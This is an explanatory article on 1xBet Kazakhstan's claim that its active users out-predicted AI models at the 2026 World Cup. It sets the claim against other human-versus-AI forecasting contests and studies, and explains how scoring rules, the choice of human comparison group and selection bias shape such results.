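# The 1xBet Kazakhstan comparison of human and AI predictions for the 2026 World Cup

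## What 1xBet Kazakhstan compared and reported

In August 2026 the bookmaker 1xBet Kazakhstan reported that its most active users had predicted the 2026 FIFA World Cup better than leading AI models. In most coverage of the tournament, "AI model" meant a large language model (LLM), a system that is trained on text and answers questions in words, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

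The company's statement is hard to find. Seven searches in Russian, two in English and one in Kazakh turned up neither a copy nor a press report of it. The searches did not extend to the company's own site or to individual Kazakh sports sites, so the full text may still be there. Without it, the following remain unknown:

- which AI models took part, and in which versions
- how many users the company counted, and what made them the "most active"
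- what the two sides had to predict: match results, exact scores, the champion or something else
- when each side made its predictions, and whether both had the same news about injuries and line-ups
- how the company scored the answers, and how far ahead the users finished

Any of these could change what the result means. For instance, the users' lead would mean little if the company chose them after seeing how well they had done, and a different scoring rule can rank a different forecaster first.

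Academic tests of the same tournament routinely give this kind of detail. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, 2026) names the four systems it tested: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in its Expert Mode. For every match, each system searched the web, gave a probability for each possible result and placed a virtual $100 bet. The data and code are public, so anyone can recompute the findings, which is not yet possible for 1xBet Kazakhstan's claim.

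### The tournament

The United States, Mexico and Canada hosted the World Cup from 11 June to 19 July 2026. AFP's *AI replaces Paul the Octopus for 2026 World Cup tips* (2026) called it the first with widely available AI chatbots. The field grew from 32 teams to a record 48, in 12 groups of four (*AI models disagree on World Cup winner just like soccer fans*, 2026). Each group played six matches, so the group stage made up 72 of the tournament's 104 matches. The other 32 were knockout matches, from the round of 32 to the final, in which Spain beat Argentina.

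A forecaster can predict that the first team wins, the teams draw, or the second team wins, which bookmakers write as 1X2. A draw is clear in the group stage, but a knockout match that is level after 90 minutes goes to extra time and perhaps to penalties, because one team has to go through. If 1xBet Kazakhstan asked about match outcomes, it would have had to decide whether predicting a draw counted as correct in such a match. Almost a third of the tournament's matches are knockout matches.

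### The company and its interest

1xBet is an online betting company that started in Russia in 2007 and has its headquarters in Limassol, Cyprus. It takes bets in much of Africa, Asia and South America, but it is barred in the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, France, Spain and other countries.

Kazakhstan allows licensed online sports betting and prohibits online casinos, according to *Kazakhstan*, a market guide by the gambling software supplier SOFTSWISS. REALBET publishes the local 1xBet app, which offers single and combination bets before and during matches, according to REALBET's App Store listing, *1xBet.kz*. The listing does not establish that REALBET holds a current licence.

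A Kazakh law in force since 9 September 2024 restricts bookmakers' advertising and bans text messages that promote gambling to mobile phone users. The regulator, Kazakhstan's Ministry of Tourism and Sports, explained the law in *Разъяснение по вопросам законодательных ограничений рекламы букмекерских контор и тотализаторов*. A published comparison of customers' predictions with AI predictions could count as advertising, depending on its wording and where it ran.

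The August result would be useful publicity for a bookmaker, because customers who believe they know football better than the best machines have one more reason to bet. They can be right and still lose money, since making a profit depends on beating the bookmaker's odds, not a chatbot's picks. 1xBet Kazakhstan had a stake in the result and, as far as anyone can tell, ran the comparison itself. That doesn't make the result false, but it is a good reason to want to see the method before giving the headline much weight.

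### What 1xBet published before the tournament

An earlier 1xBet exercise with chatbots is much better documented. In May 2026 the international brand put the same four questions to five of them: who could win the World Cup, which favourite might disappoint, which African team could go furthest, and who could win the Golden Boot, the award for the top scorer. FocusGN's *AI and Globe Cup 26* (2026) carries the press release in full, "Globe Cup 26" being 1xBet's name for the tournament. These were the main answers:

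| Chatbot | Strongest candidate | Favourite at risk | African team | Golden Boot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | France | England | Morocco | Kylian Mbappé |
| Gemini | France | Argentina | Morocco | Kylian Mbappé |
| Copilot | France | Brazil | Morocco | Kylian Mbappé |
| Claude | France | England | Morocco | Kylian Mbappé |
| Grok | Spain | England | Senegal | Kylian Mbappé |

The arguments for France were its squad depth, physical strength, tournament experience and Mbappé. Grok favored Spain for its tactical balance, midfield control and recent form.

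Spain won, so Grok picked the champion correctly and the other four chatbots did not. Argentina, Gemini's doubtful favourite, reached the final. Both results are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because each chatbot named one champion for one tournament, and even the strongest of 48 teams can be more likely to lose than to win the title.

The chatbots' answers also changed over time. ChatGPT and Claude named France in 1xBet's release, but by 13 June, a month later, AFP reported that both favoured Spain. Among chatbots that 1xBet had not asked, France's Le Chat chose France, and the Chinese systems DeepSeek and Qwen leaned towards Argentina. The change in ChatGPT's and Claude's answers could have come from new information, a different model version, a differently worded question or chance. The release gives neither the versions nor the full wording, which would help to distinguish these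 explanations. The August claim has the same problem. Even a list of product names would not fully identify the AI side, because people who asked ChatGPT in May and in June could have entered different champions under the same name.

Matooke Republic's *AI and Globe Cup 26* (2026) carried the release on 15 May, three days before FocusGN. Adesina (2026), in *AI and Globe Cup 26*, published it again in Nigeria's P.M. News on 9 July, in a section called "1xBet Win 26". The tournament was then four weeks old, but the text still included the line that it "will bring more teams, matches and data than ever before". All three outlets relied on one source, so their reports don't corroborate each other. The same caution would apply if the Kazakh statement appeared on several news sites.

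Throughout this publicity, 1xBet presented AI as an aid to users. The May release recommends chatbots for comparing teams, understanding odds and challenging "emotional or biased predictions", but leaves the final judgement to the user. The Point's *Responsible Betting* (2026), an advertisement from late June, also describes AI as an assistant that cannot guarantee a result. The August claim that users' judgement beat AI's goes further.

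1xBet also collected human predictions without betting. It ran a free contest with the gambling-industry brand SiGMA Play throughout the World Cup, and entrants earned points for correct match predictions (SoloAzar, *1xBet and SiGMA Play launch Summer Prediction Cup 2026*, 2026). No known document connects this contest with the Kazakh comparison, so its entrants and points system cannot be used to fill in the comparison's missing details.

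## How a World Cup prediction is scored

Whether 1xBet Kazakhstan's users predicted the World Cup better than AI models can depend on how the predictions are scored. The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of matches whose outcome a forecaster picked correctly. Someone who gets 45 of the 72 group matches right has a hit rate of 62.5%. The hit rate is easy to check and works for people who pick a result without giving probabilities. But it counts easy and hard matches equally and doesn't measure how sure the forecaster was.

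Many contests therefore give extra points for predicting the exact score or the teams that reach each round, or for well-judged probabilities.

### Points for exact scores

In *Five AIs predict the World Cup*, Glenister (2026) gave five AI models the same prompt asking for the score of every group match. He called the contest AIWC26 and added two entrants for comparison, a friend who follows football, listed as Human 1.0, and the Ranking Bot. The Ranking Bot is twenty lines of code that use FIFA's April ranking to predict a 1–1 draw between teams within ten places of each other and a 2–1 win for the higher-ranked team otherwise. Each prediction earned 3 points for the exact score or 1 point for only the correct outcome.

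OMGMOG's *How the five AIs actually did* (2026), a later post on Glenister's blog, gives the points, the exact scores and the outcomes that were right without the exact score. Adding the last two gives the total of correct outcomes:

| Entrant | Points | Exact scores | Outcome only | All correct outcomes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 10 | 37 | 47 | 65.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64 | 9 | 37 | 46 | 63.9% |
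| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62 | 8 | 38 | 46 | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62 | 10 | 32 | 42 | 58.3% |
| Ranking Bot | 59 | 7 | 38 | 45 | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 6 | 34 | 40 | 55.6% |
| Human 1.0 | 52 | 6 | 34 | 40 | 55.6% |

The two Gemini models tied on points, although Pro got four more outcomes right. Flash made up the difference with two more exact scores, each worth two points more than a correct outcome alone. If an exact score had earned 2 points, Pro would have led by 54 to 52. At 5 points, Flash would have led by 82 to 78. The Ranking Bot finished fifth of seven on points but fourth by hit rate, ahead of Flash.

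Human 1.0 finished joint last by either measure. His picks reached Glenister about twenty minutes after the first match kicked off, though he said he had written them down beforehand. Glenister believed him and counted them all. The point Human 1.0 earned from that match brought him level with GPT-5.5.

The difference between what forecasters pick and what they believe is clearest with draws. Twenty of the 72 group matches were draws, close to the usual quarter, but a draw is seldom the most likely result of any one match. GPT-5.5 predicted 21 draws, but only six were in the right matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted ten and got four right. By picking a winner more often, it got two fewer draws right than GPT-5.5 but eight more wins. So forecasters who want a high hit rate should predict fewer draws than they expect to see.

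Some matches did not separate the entrants. All seven predicted 1–1 for Egypt against Iran and earned 3 points each. All five models and the Ranking Bot predicted that Belgium would win its three group matches, but it won one. The matches on which the entrants disagreed decided the ranking, and there were far fewer than 72 of them.

### When a knockout match is level after 90 minutes

Spain scored the winning goal in the final in extra time, in the 106th minute, according to PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026). The match was 0–0 after 90 minutes, so a prediction that Spain would win was wrong if only the score at that point counts, but right if the winner is the team that wins the trophy.

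Small prediction games differed on how to grade a knockout match that was level after 90 minutes. WC26 Pool graded it as a draw, while WC Picks 2026's *Scoring Rules* counted it as a win for the team that advanced. Nine of the 32 knockout matches were level after 90 minutes, according to the University of Tulsa's *Tournament Schedule & Results* (2026), the records of an office prediction game. Extra time decided five of them and penalties the other four. Counting all nine as draws gives 29 draws over the whole tournament instead of 20.

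A forecaster who picked a winner in every knockout match could therefore gain up to nine correct outcomes from the definition alone, or almost nine percentage points over 104 matches. In AIWC26's group stage, only seven correct outcomes separated first place from last. A comparison between people and AI would be badly skewed if one side predicted who would go through and the other predicted the result after 90 minutes.

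AIWC26 mixed the two rules once the knockout rounds began. The exact 90-minute score earned 3 points and the right winner earned 2, but an entrant who picked the wrong winner got nothing, even with the exact score. Australia and Egypt drew 1–1 before Egypt won on penalties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Ranking Bot had both predicted 1–1, but OMGMOG's (2026) round-of-32 totals imply that Claude got 3 points and the Ranking Bot got none. When the Ranking Bot predicted a draw, it picked the higher-ranked team to advance, which in this match was Australia.

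The same thing happened to its 1–1 prediction for the Netherlands against Morocco. With 3 points for each of those two scores, the Ranking Bot would have come first in the round with 34 points instead of sixth with 28. By contrast, the University of Tulsa's *Game Rules & Scoring* gave 90% of the points for an exact drawn score even if the predicted team did not advance.

AIWC26's table lists Belgium–Senegal and Argentina–Cape Verde as 3–2, the scores after extra time rather than after 90 minutes. This changed nobody's points, because no entrant had predicted the 90-minute or final score of either match.

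AIWC26 also had a different leader in each of these rounds. Human 1.0 was last in the round of 32 and first in the round of 16, with the Ranking Bot second. Gemini 3.5 Flash was last in the round of 16 but led the semi-final table in OMGMOG's *AI vs AI World Cup 2026 sweepstake* (2026). Luck could easily explain the change between those two rounds, since the round of 16 had eight matches and the semi-finals had two. Still, someone who chose which round to report after seeing the results could have reported a human victory.

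### Points for a whole bracket

In a bracket contest, forecasters predict the winner of every knockout match in advance, including the final. Correct picks in later rounds usually earn more points. The radio station Arizona Sports' *2026 Bracket of Nations* gave 1 point for each correct winner in the round of 32, then 2, 4 and 8 in the next three rounds, and 16 for the champion. Since the number of matches halves each round, every round is worth 16 points in total, and picking the champion earns as much as picking all 16 winners in the round of 32.

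Contests also differ in whether a pick counts when the team reaches the round by a route the entrant didn't predict. In The Peak's *When you can make picks*, a pick counted only if the team won the match in the slot where the entrant had placed it. WC Predictor's *Second Chance World Cup Bracket* awarded points if the team reached the round by any route.

Group K shows how one early error spreads. Colombia and Portugal drew 0–0 in their last group match, so Colombia won the group and Portugal came second. Portugal then faced Croatia and Spain, while Colombia faced Ghana and Switzerland. Anyone who had predicted a Portugal win would have swapped the two teams' places in the group and the bracket. The hit rate counts this as one wrong pick out of 72, but a strict bracket also counts every later pairing that involves either team as wrong.

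The largest AI test of this kind was a study by Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*. They asked ten AI assistants for a single forecast of the entire tournament before it began: every group score, every group table, the full bracket and the final placings. Each assistant got the same prompt and the same data, through the ordinary consumer apps, and answered once. The points added up as follows:

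- **Group matches:** 5 for the exact score, 3 for the outcome, 2 for the winning team if there was one, and 1 for the goal difference. A perfect 2–1 earned 11, and a perfect draw 9.
- **Group tables:** 5 for the group winner, 5 for the right top two in either order, 3 for each team that qualified and 2 for each team in its exact place.
- **Knockout rounds:** for each correct team, 2 in the round of 32, 4 in the round of 16, 6 in the quarter-finals, 8 in the semi-finals and 12 in the final.
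- **Final placings:** 20 for the champion, 10 for the runner-up, 8 for third place and 5 for fourth.

This was the final ranking, with the last two kinds of points combined under "Knockout":

| Place | Assistant | Total | Group matches | Group tables | Knockout | Group hit rate | Champion picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 Thinking | 744 | 254 | 248 | 242 | 58.33% | Spain |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 717 | 261 | 264 | 192 | 62.50% | Brazil |
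| 3 | Gemini | 699 | 259 | 248 | 192 | 61.11% | France |
| 4 | Qwen 3.7 | 687 | 270 | 221 | 196 | 58.33% | Argentina |
| 5 | DeepSeek | 599 | 247 | 246 | 106 | 58.33% | Brazil |
| 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 591 | 268 | 255 | 68 | 63.89% | Argentina |
| 7 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 568 | 246 | 248 | 74 | 59.72% | France |
| 8 | Perplexity | 552 | 257 | 257 | 38 | 58.33% | Brazil |
| 9 | Perplexity Pro | 530 | 270 | 260 | 0 | 58.33% | Brazil |
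| 10 | Grok | 496 | 257 | 239 | 0 | 58.33% | France |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best group-stage hit rate, with 46 correct outcomes, but finished sixth overall. GPT-5.5 Thinking won despite having 42 correct group-stage outcomes, the joint lowest. Perplexity Pro led until the knockout points were added and finished ninth.

The ranking of the ten assistants depended almost entirely on their knockout brackets. Their total points had a correlation of 0.986 with their knockout points and 0.055 with their group-match points. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

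The knockout stage separated the assistants' scores more than the group matches did, although it carried only about a fifth of the available points. Given the actual results, a perfect forecast would have earned 1,339 points, 275 of them for the knockout stage. The assistants all scored between 246 and 270 on the group matches, but their knockout scores ranged from 0 to 242.

Many points could depend on one match. Four assistants picked Brazil as champion, and Norway knocked it out in the round of 16. Under the published scheme, those assistants could still earn 6 points for Brazil's progress, but they lost the chance to earn another 46.

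Some of the knockout scores seem inconsistent with that scheme. Only 16 of the 48 teams went out in the group stage, so any list of 32 qualifiers must contain at least 16 correct ones and earn at least 32 points. Yet Grok and Perplexity Pro have zero. Claude's 68 also seems low. Its predicted champion, Argentina, reached the final, which should have been worth 32 points. At least 15 other correct qualifiers would add 30, leaving no more than six points for everything else Claude got right.

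Shianifar and Faiud don't explain the zeros. Missing or unreadable brackets could have caused them, and the other low scores might be due to a stricter rule than the published one. The correlation with knockout points is still 0.98 without the two zero entries, so the bracket decided the ranking either way. But Claude's sixth place may be due partly to the scoring program and partly to its predictions.

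The study had no human entrants and no bookmaker's odds for comparison, so it can't show whether people or AI did better. It also ran each assistant only once. GPT-5.5 got 45 of the 72 group outcomes right in this study and 40 of the same 72 in AIWC26.

### Scoring probabilities

All these rules score a pick. A probability forecast gives a percentage for each possible outcome, such as 60% for a win by the first team, 25% for a draw and 15% for a win by the second team. One way to test such forecasts is to bet on them and count the profit, but the profit also depends on the bookmaker's odds. The usual measure of the forecast itself is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950.

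To calculate it, give the outcome that happened a value of 1 and the other two a value of 0. Subtract each value from the probability forecast for that outcome, square the three differences and add them up. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 2 is the score for complete certainty in something that didn't happen. If the first team wins, the 60/25/15 forecast scores

(0.60 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² + (0.15 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.245.

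If the match is drawn, it scores

(0.60 − 0)² + (0.25 − 1)² + (0.15 − 0)² = 0.36 + 0.5625 + 0.0225 = 0.945.

Some publications divide the sum by the number of outcomes, so Brier scores from different places aren't always comparable.

Now take a second forecaster who favours the same team but puts its chances at 90%, with 5% for each of the other outcomes. The two have the same hit rate whatever happens, because they always pick the same team. Their Brier scores are very different. The last column below shows what each forecast would average over many matches in which 60/25/15 were the true chances:

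| Forecast | First team wins | Draw | Second team wins | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/25/15 | 0.245 | 0.945 | 1.145 | 0.555 |
| 90/5/5 | 0.015 | 1.715 | 1.715 | 0.695 |
| Equal thirds | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The overconfident forecaster scores better whenever the first team wins, which is most of the time, but still has a worse average than someone who gives every outcome the same chance. The true probabilities, 60/25/15, have the best average score, so forecasters do best by giving the probabilities they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Hit rate is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 60% and 90% earn the same credit. Under the Brier score, a forecaster can also give every close match a 30% chance of a draw and get some credit when one happens, without ever having to pick a draw.

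Most of the World Cup contests didn't collect the numbers needed for this. In AIWC26, each model gave one confidence figure per pick. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence averaged 45%, but its hit rate was 65%. GPT-5.5's confidence averaged 64%, and its hit rate was 56%. OMGMOG credits the two Claude models' success to their honesty about uncertainty, but the points scheme didn't use the confidence figures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of any model between average confidence and hit rate. In Shianifar and Faiud's study, the correlation between average confidence and group hit rate was close to zero (−0.060).

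A three-way Brier score can't be calculated from a single confidence figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted with 55% confidence that Mexico would beat South Africa, and Mexico won. If 55% was its probability of a Mexican win, the forecast scores between 0.30 and 0.41, depending on how the other 45% is split between a draw and a South African win.

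## Which people were compared with the AI models

1xBet Kazakhstan compared AI models with its "most active users". Other comparisons from the same World Cup used "fans", "users" or "the public". These words can refer to four different things:

- the average person, whose hit rate is the mean for everyone who took part
- the most common pick of a crowd, which treats the whole group as one forecaster
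- a group chosen for its activity, such as the customers who made the most predictions
- the best individual, whom the organisers find by looking at everyone's results afterwards

The same predictions can give a different answer for each. Suppose that in every match 60% of a crowd picks the favourite, 25% picks a draw and 15% picks the other team, and that the results fall in the same proportions. The crowd's most common pick is always the favourite, so its hit rate is 60%. The average person is right less often, because many people pick something else:

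0.60 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.445, or 44.5%.

An AI model with a hit rate of 50% would beat the average person and lose to the crowd. The best individual could beat both the model and the crowd, and would tend to score higher in a larger crowd, because more people means more chances of a lucky run. A group of active users could have almost any hit rate, depending on who is in it and whether the company averages their results, takes their most common pick or reports only the best result.

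Some contests avoid the problem by naming one person in advance. Human 1.0, the football fan in OMGMOG's tables, was named this way, but his results are evidence only about him.

### The Lenovo and Migu contest

A contest in China compared AI models with the average person. Migu, a broadcaster with the rights to the tournament, and Lenovo, FIFA's official technology partner, ran the contest, which PR Newswire's *Migu and Lenovo Turn World Cup Predictions into a Human vs. AI Competition* (2026) called the "Human vs. AI World Cup Challenge". It opened on 28 May and had attracted more than 25 million people a month later, according to *12大AI集体预测世界杯* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技). By the end it had attracted more than 42 million.

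The AI side consisted of 12 Chinese models: DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, Zhipu, StepFun, Baidu's Ernie, Tencent's Hunyuan, China Mobile's Jiutian, iFlytek's Spark, SenseTime's Raccoon and Lenovo's own Tianxi. Before the tournament, the entrants predicted which 32 teams would get through the group stage. They then predicted the outcome and score of individual matches.

The organisers released running totals. 刘 (2026), in *12个国产AI猜了100场球*, reported the figures after 100 matches for the business news outlet Yicai, and 人民日报 (2026), the newspaper known in English as People's Daily, carried the final ones:

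| Point in the tournament | AI models | People | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June | 43.8% | 54.4% | People, by 10.6 points |
| 25 June, after 66 matches | 61.9% | 54.6% | AI, by 7.3 points |
| After 100 matches | 65.7% | 58.9% | AI, by 6.8 points |
| After all 104 matches | 64.5% | 56.8% | AI, by 7.7 points |

In the final count, the AI models made 805 correct picks out of 1,248. Jiutian and Qwen tied for first among the models, with 72 correct picks each out of 104, or 69.2%. The models predicted the exact score correctly 151 times out of 1,248, or 12.1%.

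People's early lead was based on very few matches. On 13 June, two days into the tournament, the 12 models had a combined hit rate of 43.8%, which is possible only after four matches (21 correct picks out of 48) or eight (42 out of 96). The models went ahead on 18 June. The organisers attribute this to the models making better use of information about form, line-ups and points as it built up. Draws probably mattered too. 凤凰网科技 counted nine draws early in the group stage, and the models got only about three of their 108 picks for those matches right.

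The models still did poorly on draws. Over the first 100 matches, 81.0% of their picks were right in the 76 matches with a winner, compared with 17.0% in the 24 draws. The organisers seem to have graded knockout matches on the score after extra time, since the 24 draws match the total of 20 group-stage draws and four penalty shoot-outs.

In 15 of those 100 matches, all 12 models were wrong. Eleven of the 15 were draws, and the underdog won the other four. All 36 of the models' picks were wrong for the matches in which Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil were knocked out. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, all 12 would almost never have missed the same match.

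This agreement makes the average model hard to compare with the average person. Before Uruguay played Cape Verde, all 12 models picked Uruguay. The match ended 2–2, and more than 10% of viewers had predicted a draw, according to *AI穿过世界杯，发现高光仍属于人类*, an article on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). The average person did slightly better than the average model in that match. But the favourite wins more often than not, and when it does, the people who picked against it lower the human average. The 12 models nearly always pick the favourite, so their average is close to the share of matches the favourite wins.

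Some of the models' 7.7-point lead could therefore be due to the models agreeing with each other more than people do. The organisers could test this by publishing the hit rate of the public's most common pick, but 刘 and 人民日报 give only the average hit rate. The most common pick for champion was wrong among both the models and the public. Five models chose Brazil, four France, two Argentina and one Spain, while the public most often chose France, followed by Argentina.

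People's average accuracy fell from 58.9% after 100 matches to 56.8% after 104. If every match counted equally, only about 4% of their picks in the last four matches could have been right. That is hard to believe, because Spain and Argentina won their semi-finals and were both among the public's six favourite teams.

A more likely explanation is that the average counts every pick equally, so a semi-final with millions of entrants counts for more than a group match with few. The models got 17 of their 48 picks right in the last four matches, or 35%. If people did equally well and made about 9% of all their picks on those matches, people's average would have fallen by the reported amount. The organisers may instead have averaged the hit rates of individual users, including many who joined late and predicted only a few matches.

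The human and AI averages cover different mixes of matches. The busiest match drew predictions from just over 7 million people, about a sixth of everyone who took part. The average participant therefore predicted at most about 17 of the 104 matches, whereas each model predicted all of them. Some models also revised their picks. StepFun's model changed its picks more than 200 times, while people tended to keep theirs, according to Migu's general manager, Li Li.

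#### The tiler who beat every model

The best individual result came from a 29-year-old tiler from Chongqing, whom the press called Mr Li. He named 31 of the 32 teams that got through the group stage, missing only Cape Verde. Hunyuan was the best model with 29, and the other 11 models got between 24 and 28. Mr Li also predicted that Spain would win the tournament. Another user correctly predicted nearly 20 match outcomes in a row, while the longest run by any model was Qwen's 14.

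The organisers put the probability of Mr Li's list at about 1 in 181 million, under simplified assumptions. That matches the chance of getting exactly 31 of the 32 teams right by picking a possible list at random. The top two teams in each group go through with eight of the 12 third-placed teams, which allows about 42 billion different lists, and 232 of those have exactly 31 teams right.

People who follow football don't choose teams at random. A random list would have about 21 correct teams on average, and even the lowest-scoring model had 24. Mr Li's list was remarkable, but he was the best of a huge number of people, while Hunyuan was the best of 12 models. His result is therefore weak evidence of whether people in general predict better than AI.

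#### The organisers' own models

Lenovo was both an organiser and an entrant. Its Tianxi model predicted 27 of the 32 qualifiers correctly, level with DeepSeek and Zhipu and behind three others. Migu was also connected to an entrant through its owner, China Mobile, whose Jiutian model finished joint first on match outcomes.

钛媒体 describes the tournament as a marketing opportunity for AI companies. A win for AI suited Lenovo, just as a win for customers would suit a bookmaker. There is no sign that the organisers altered any result, but they chose the average person as the main comparison, the easiest of the four human opponents to beat.

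### The Shanghai Jiao Tong study

*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compared 13 AI systems with an internal group of 152 users on the tournament's 104 matches. For the human prediction, it scored the group's most common pick for each match.

The systems made their predictions 24 hours before each match. Nine of them received the same package of squads, recent form, statistics, news and any available betting odds, and could not search the web. The other four received only the fixture and had to find their own information. Each system gave a probability for each outcome, a score, and predictions about players, goals, cards and match statistics. Goals in extra time counted, as in the Lenovo and Migu contest.

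The study also included two betting baselines. One was the most likely result according to the bookmaker BetVictor's odds, and the other came from Polymarket, a market where people trade on the outcome of events. These were the results, in order of hit rate:

| Forecaster | Information | Matches | Hit rate | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Thinking + Search) | Own search | 58 | 70.7% | 17.2% |
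| **Fans' most common pick** | – | 94 | 69.7% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Thinking) | Package | 95 | 68.4% | 15.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Package | 101 | 68.3% | 12.9% |
| **BetVictor** | – | 104 | 68.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (Search) | Own search | 97 | 68.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | Package | 103 | 68.0% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Package | 103 | 68.0% | 11.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | Package | 102 | 67.6% | 10.8% |
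| GPT-5.4 | Package | 102 | 65.7% | 11.8% |
| **Polymarket** | – | 104 | 65.4% | 8.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Package | 101 | 65.3% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Thinking + Search) | Own search | 85 | 63.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Package | 104 | 61.5% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Thinking) | Package | 102 | 59.8% | 12.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Own search | 58 | 58.6% | 12.1% |

The best AI system beat the fans by one percentage point and the bookmaker by 2.4, but the fans beat the other 12 systems. Together, the 13 systems got about 66% of their picks right, about four points below the fans.

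Claude's lead over the fans is also very small. It got 41 of 58 matches right, and one more mistake would have lowered its hit rate to 69.0%, below theirs. The three leading figures come from different sets of matches, because a system's failed or invalid responses didn't count as wrong predictions. The missing matches can affect a hit rate a lot because some matches are much easier to predict. The systems' average hit rate was 75.5% when the betting market gave one outcome at least a 65% chance, but 55.4% when it gave no outcome more than 50%. A fair comparison would use only the matches that Claude, the fans and the bookmaker all predicted.

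BetVictor's odds may also have had a small timing advantage. They were the last odds stored before the match, so they could reflect news from the final 24 hours, after the AI systems had made their predictions.

The most impressive AI lead in the study is on Wang and colleagues' Scoreline measure, which gives partial credit for nearly correct scores. An exact score earns 100 points. Otherwise, the correct outcome earns 45, with up to 55 more for being close on the goal difference, the total goals and each team's goals. Claude with search averaged 68.5, against 53.4 for both the fans and BetVictor. However, the study stretches these averages to make small differences easier to see. Reversing the formula gives about 73.8 for Claude and 70.7 for the fans, which reduces the lead from 15 points to three.

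#### Whether web search helped

Three models took part both with the package and with their own search. Their hit rates were higher with search, by 2.3 points for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 3.7 points for Gemini. But the versions with search had fewer valid predictions, especially Claude's, so the hit rates with and without search cover different sets of matches.

The results differed on other measures. Only Claude predicted a larger share of exact scores correctly with search. On the study's overall score, which also covers players, events, match statistics and the tournament as a whole, Gemini did better with search, while Claude and GPT-5.4 did worse. Wang and colleagues found no reliable gain from search.

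The models without search already had squads, news and odds in their package, so the result doesn't mean that current information is useless. The test compared a model's own search with a good briefing. It doesn't show how a chatbot with neither search nor a briefing would have done, which could matter for 1xBet Kazakhstan's comparison if the company asked for picks without providing match information.

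#### Why the two studies seem to disagree

AI beat people comfortably in the Lenovo and Migu contest, but most AI systems lost to the fans in the Shanghai Jiao Tong study. The AI sides did almost equally well, with hit rates of 64.5% and about 66%. The human figures were 13 points apart:

| Comparison | Who counted as "people" | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo and Migu | Average of more than 42 million participants | 56.8% | 64.5% |
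| Wang and colleagues | Most common pick of 152 users | 69.7% | About 66% |

We would expect a gap of this size when comparing an average with a most common pick, but other factors may contribute. An internal group of 152 could know more about football than the general public, and the fans' figure leaves out ten matches. These numbers don't show that Chinese contestants were poor forecasters or that the fans in the Shanghai study were exceptional.

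AI results can also vary between comparisons. Qwen got 72 of 104 matches right in the Lenovo and Migu contest, while Qwen3.7 Max got 64 of the same 104 in the Shanghai study. Different model versions, information or prediction deadlines could each explain the gap.

### Users chosen for their activity

Neither study chose people by how active they were, so neither directly tests the group that 1xBet Kazakhstan counted. It matters a great deal when the company chose such a group.

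If the company had listed its most active customers before the first match, based on the previous season, and then counted everyone on the list, they would have been a fair group of keen followers. They might well predict better than the average person, and a result in their favour would be interesting.

Choosing the people to compare after the tournament is riskier, because people who lose tend to stop predicting. Suppose 1,600 users each have a 50% chance of picking any match correctly. After four matches, about 500 will have at most one correct pick. If those 500 give up, the remaining 1,100 will have an average hit rate of 64%, although they are no better at predicting than the people who left.

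If nobody else leaves, the remaining users' advantage fades. Their average would be about 53% after 20 matches and 50.5% after 104. The advantage lasts longer if people keep dropping out after each bad run, or if "most active" users needed only a few predictions to qualify. The bias could also go the other way, since some gamblers bet more after a loss to try to win their money back.

Active users may also have chosen which matches to predict. In the Shanghai study, AI systems did about ten points better on matches with a heavy favourite than they did overall. Customers as skilled as the models could therefore have beaten them by about ten points if they predicted only those matches while the models had to predict all 104. But if the company counted bets instead of free predictions, the users' hit rate could understate their skill, because a bettor may back an unlikely result for its high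 payout without expecting it to happen.

1xBet Kazakhstan's result is quite plausible if the company scored the most common pick among its active users. The 152 fans in the Shanghai study beat nearly every AI system when scored that way. The result would be even less surprising if the company reported only its best users' predictions, because a large customer base will almost always include someone who did better than a handful of chatbots.

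The claim would be stronger if the higher average were for all active users. To match the AI models in the Lenovo and Migu contest, those users would have had to do nearly eight points better than that contest's average participant. Keen followers might manage this, but neither study provides evidence that they did. Most readers would probably still take the headline to make this stronger claim, that a typical active customer predicts better than a chatbot.

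## How AI models arrive at a match prediction

An LLM predicts a match the same way it answers any other question, by generating text piece by piece based on what its training makes likely to come next. This doesn't require a calculation. If the answer gives Brazil a 55% chance, that number could come from football knowledge in the training data, a web page the system has just found, or reasoning written out first. The process is usually partly random, so the same question can produce a different pick the next day.

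### One prediction from start to finish

Ding published an example from the round of 16, when Brazil played Norway. The prompt, sent about 24 hours before kick-off, named the match and set a fixed format for the reply, with the probabilities, the virtual bet, the reasoning and the sources. One system gave Brazil 55%, a draw 25% and Norway 20%, and bet $40 on Brazil. It cited Brazil's squad depth, but also the threat from Erling Haaland and Martin Ødegaard and Norway's "historical edge". Brazil counted as the pick because it had the highest probability.

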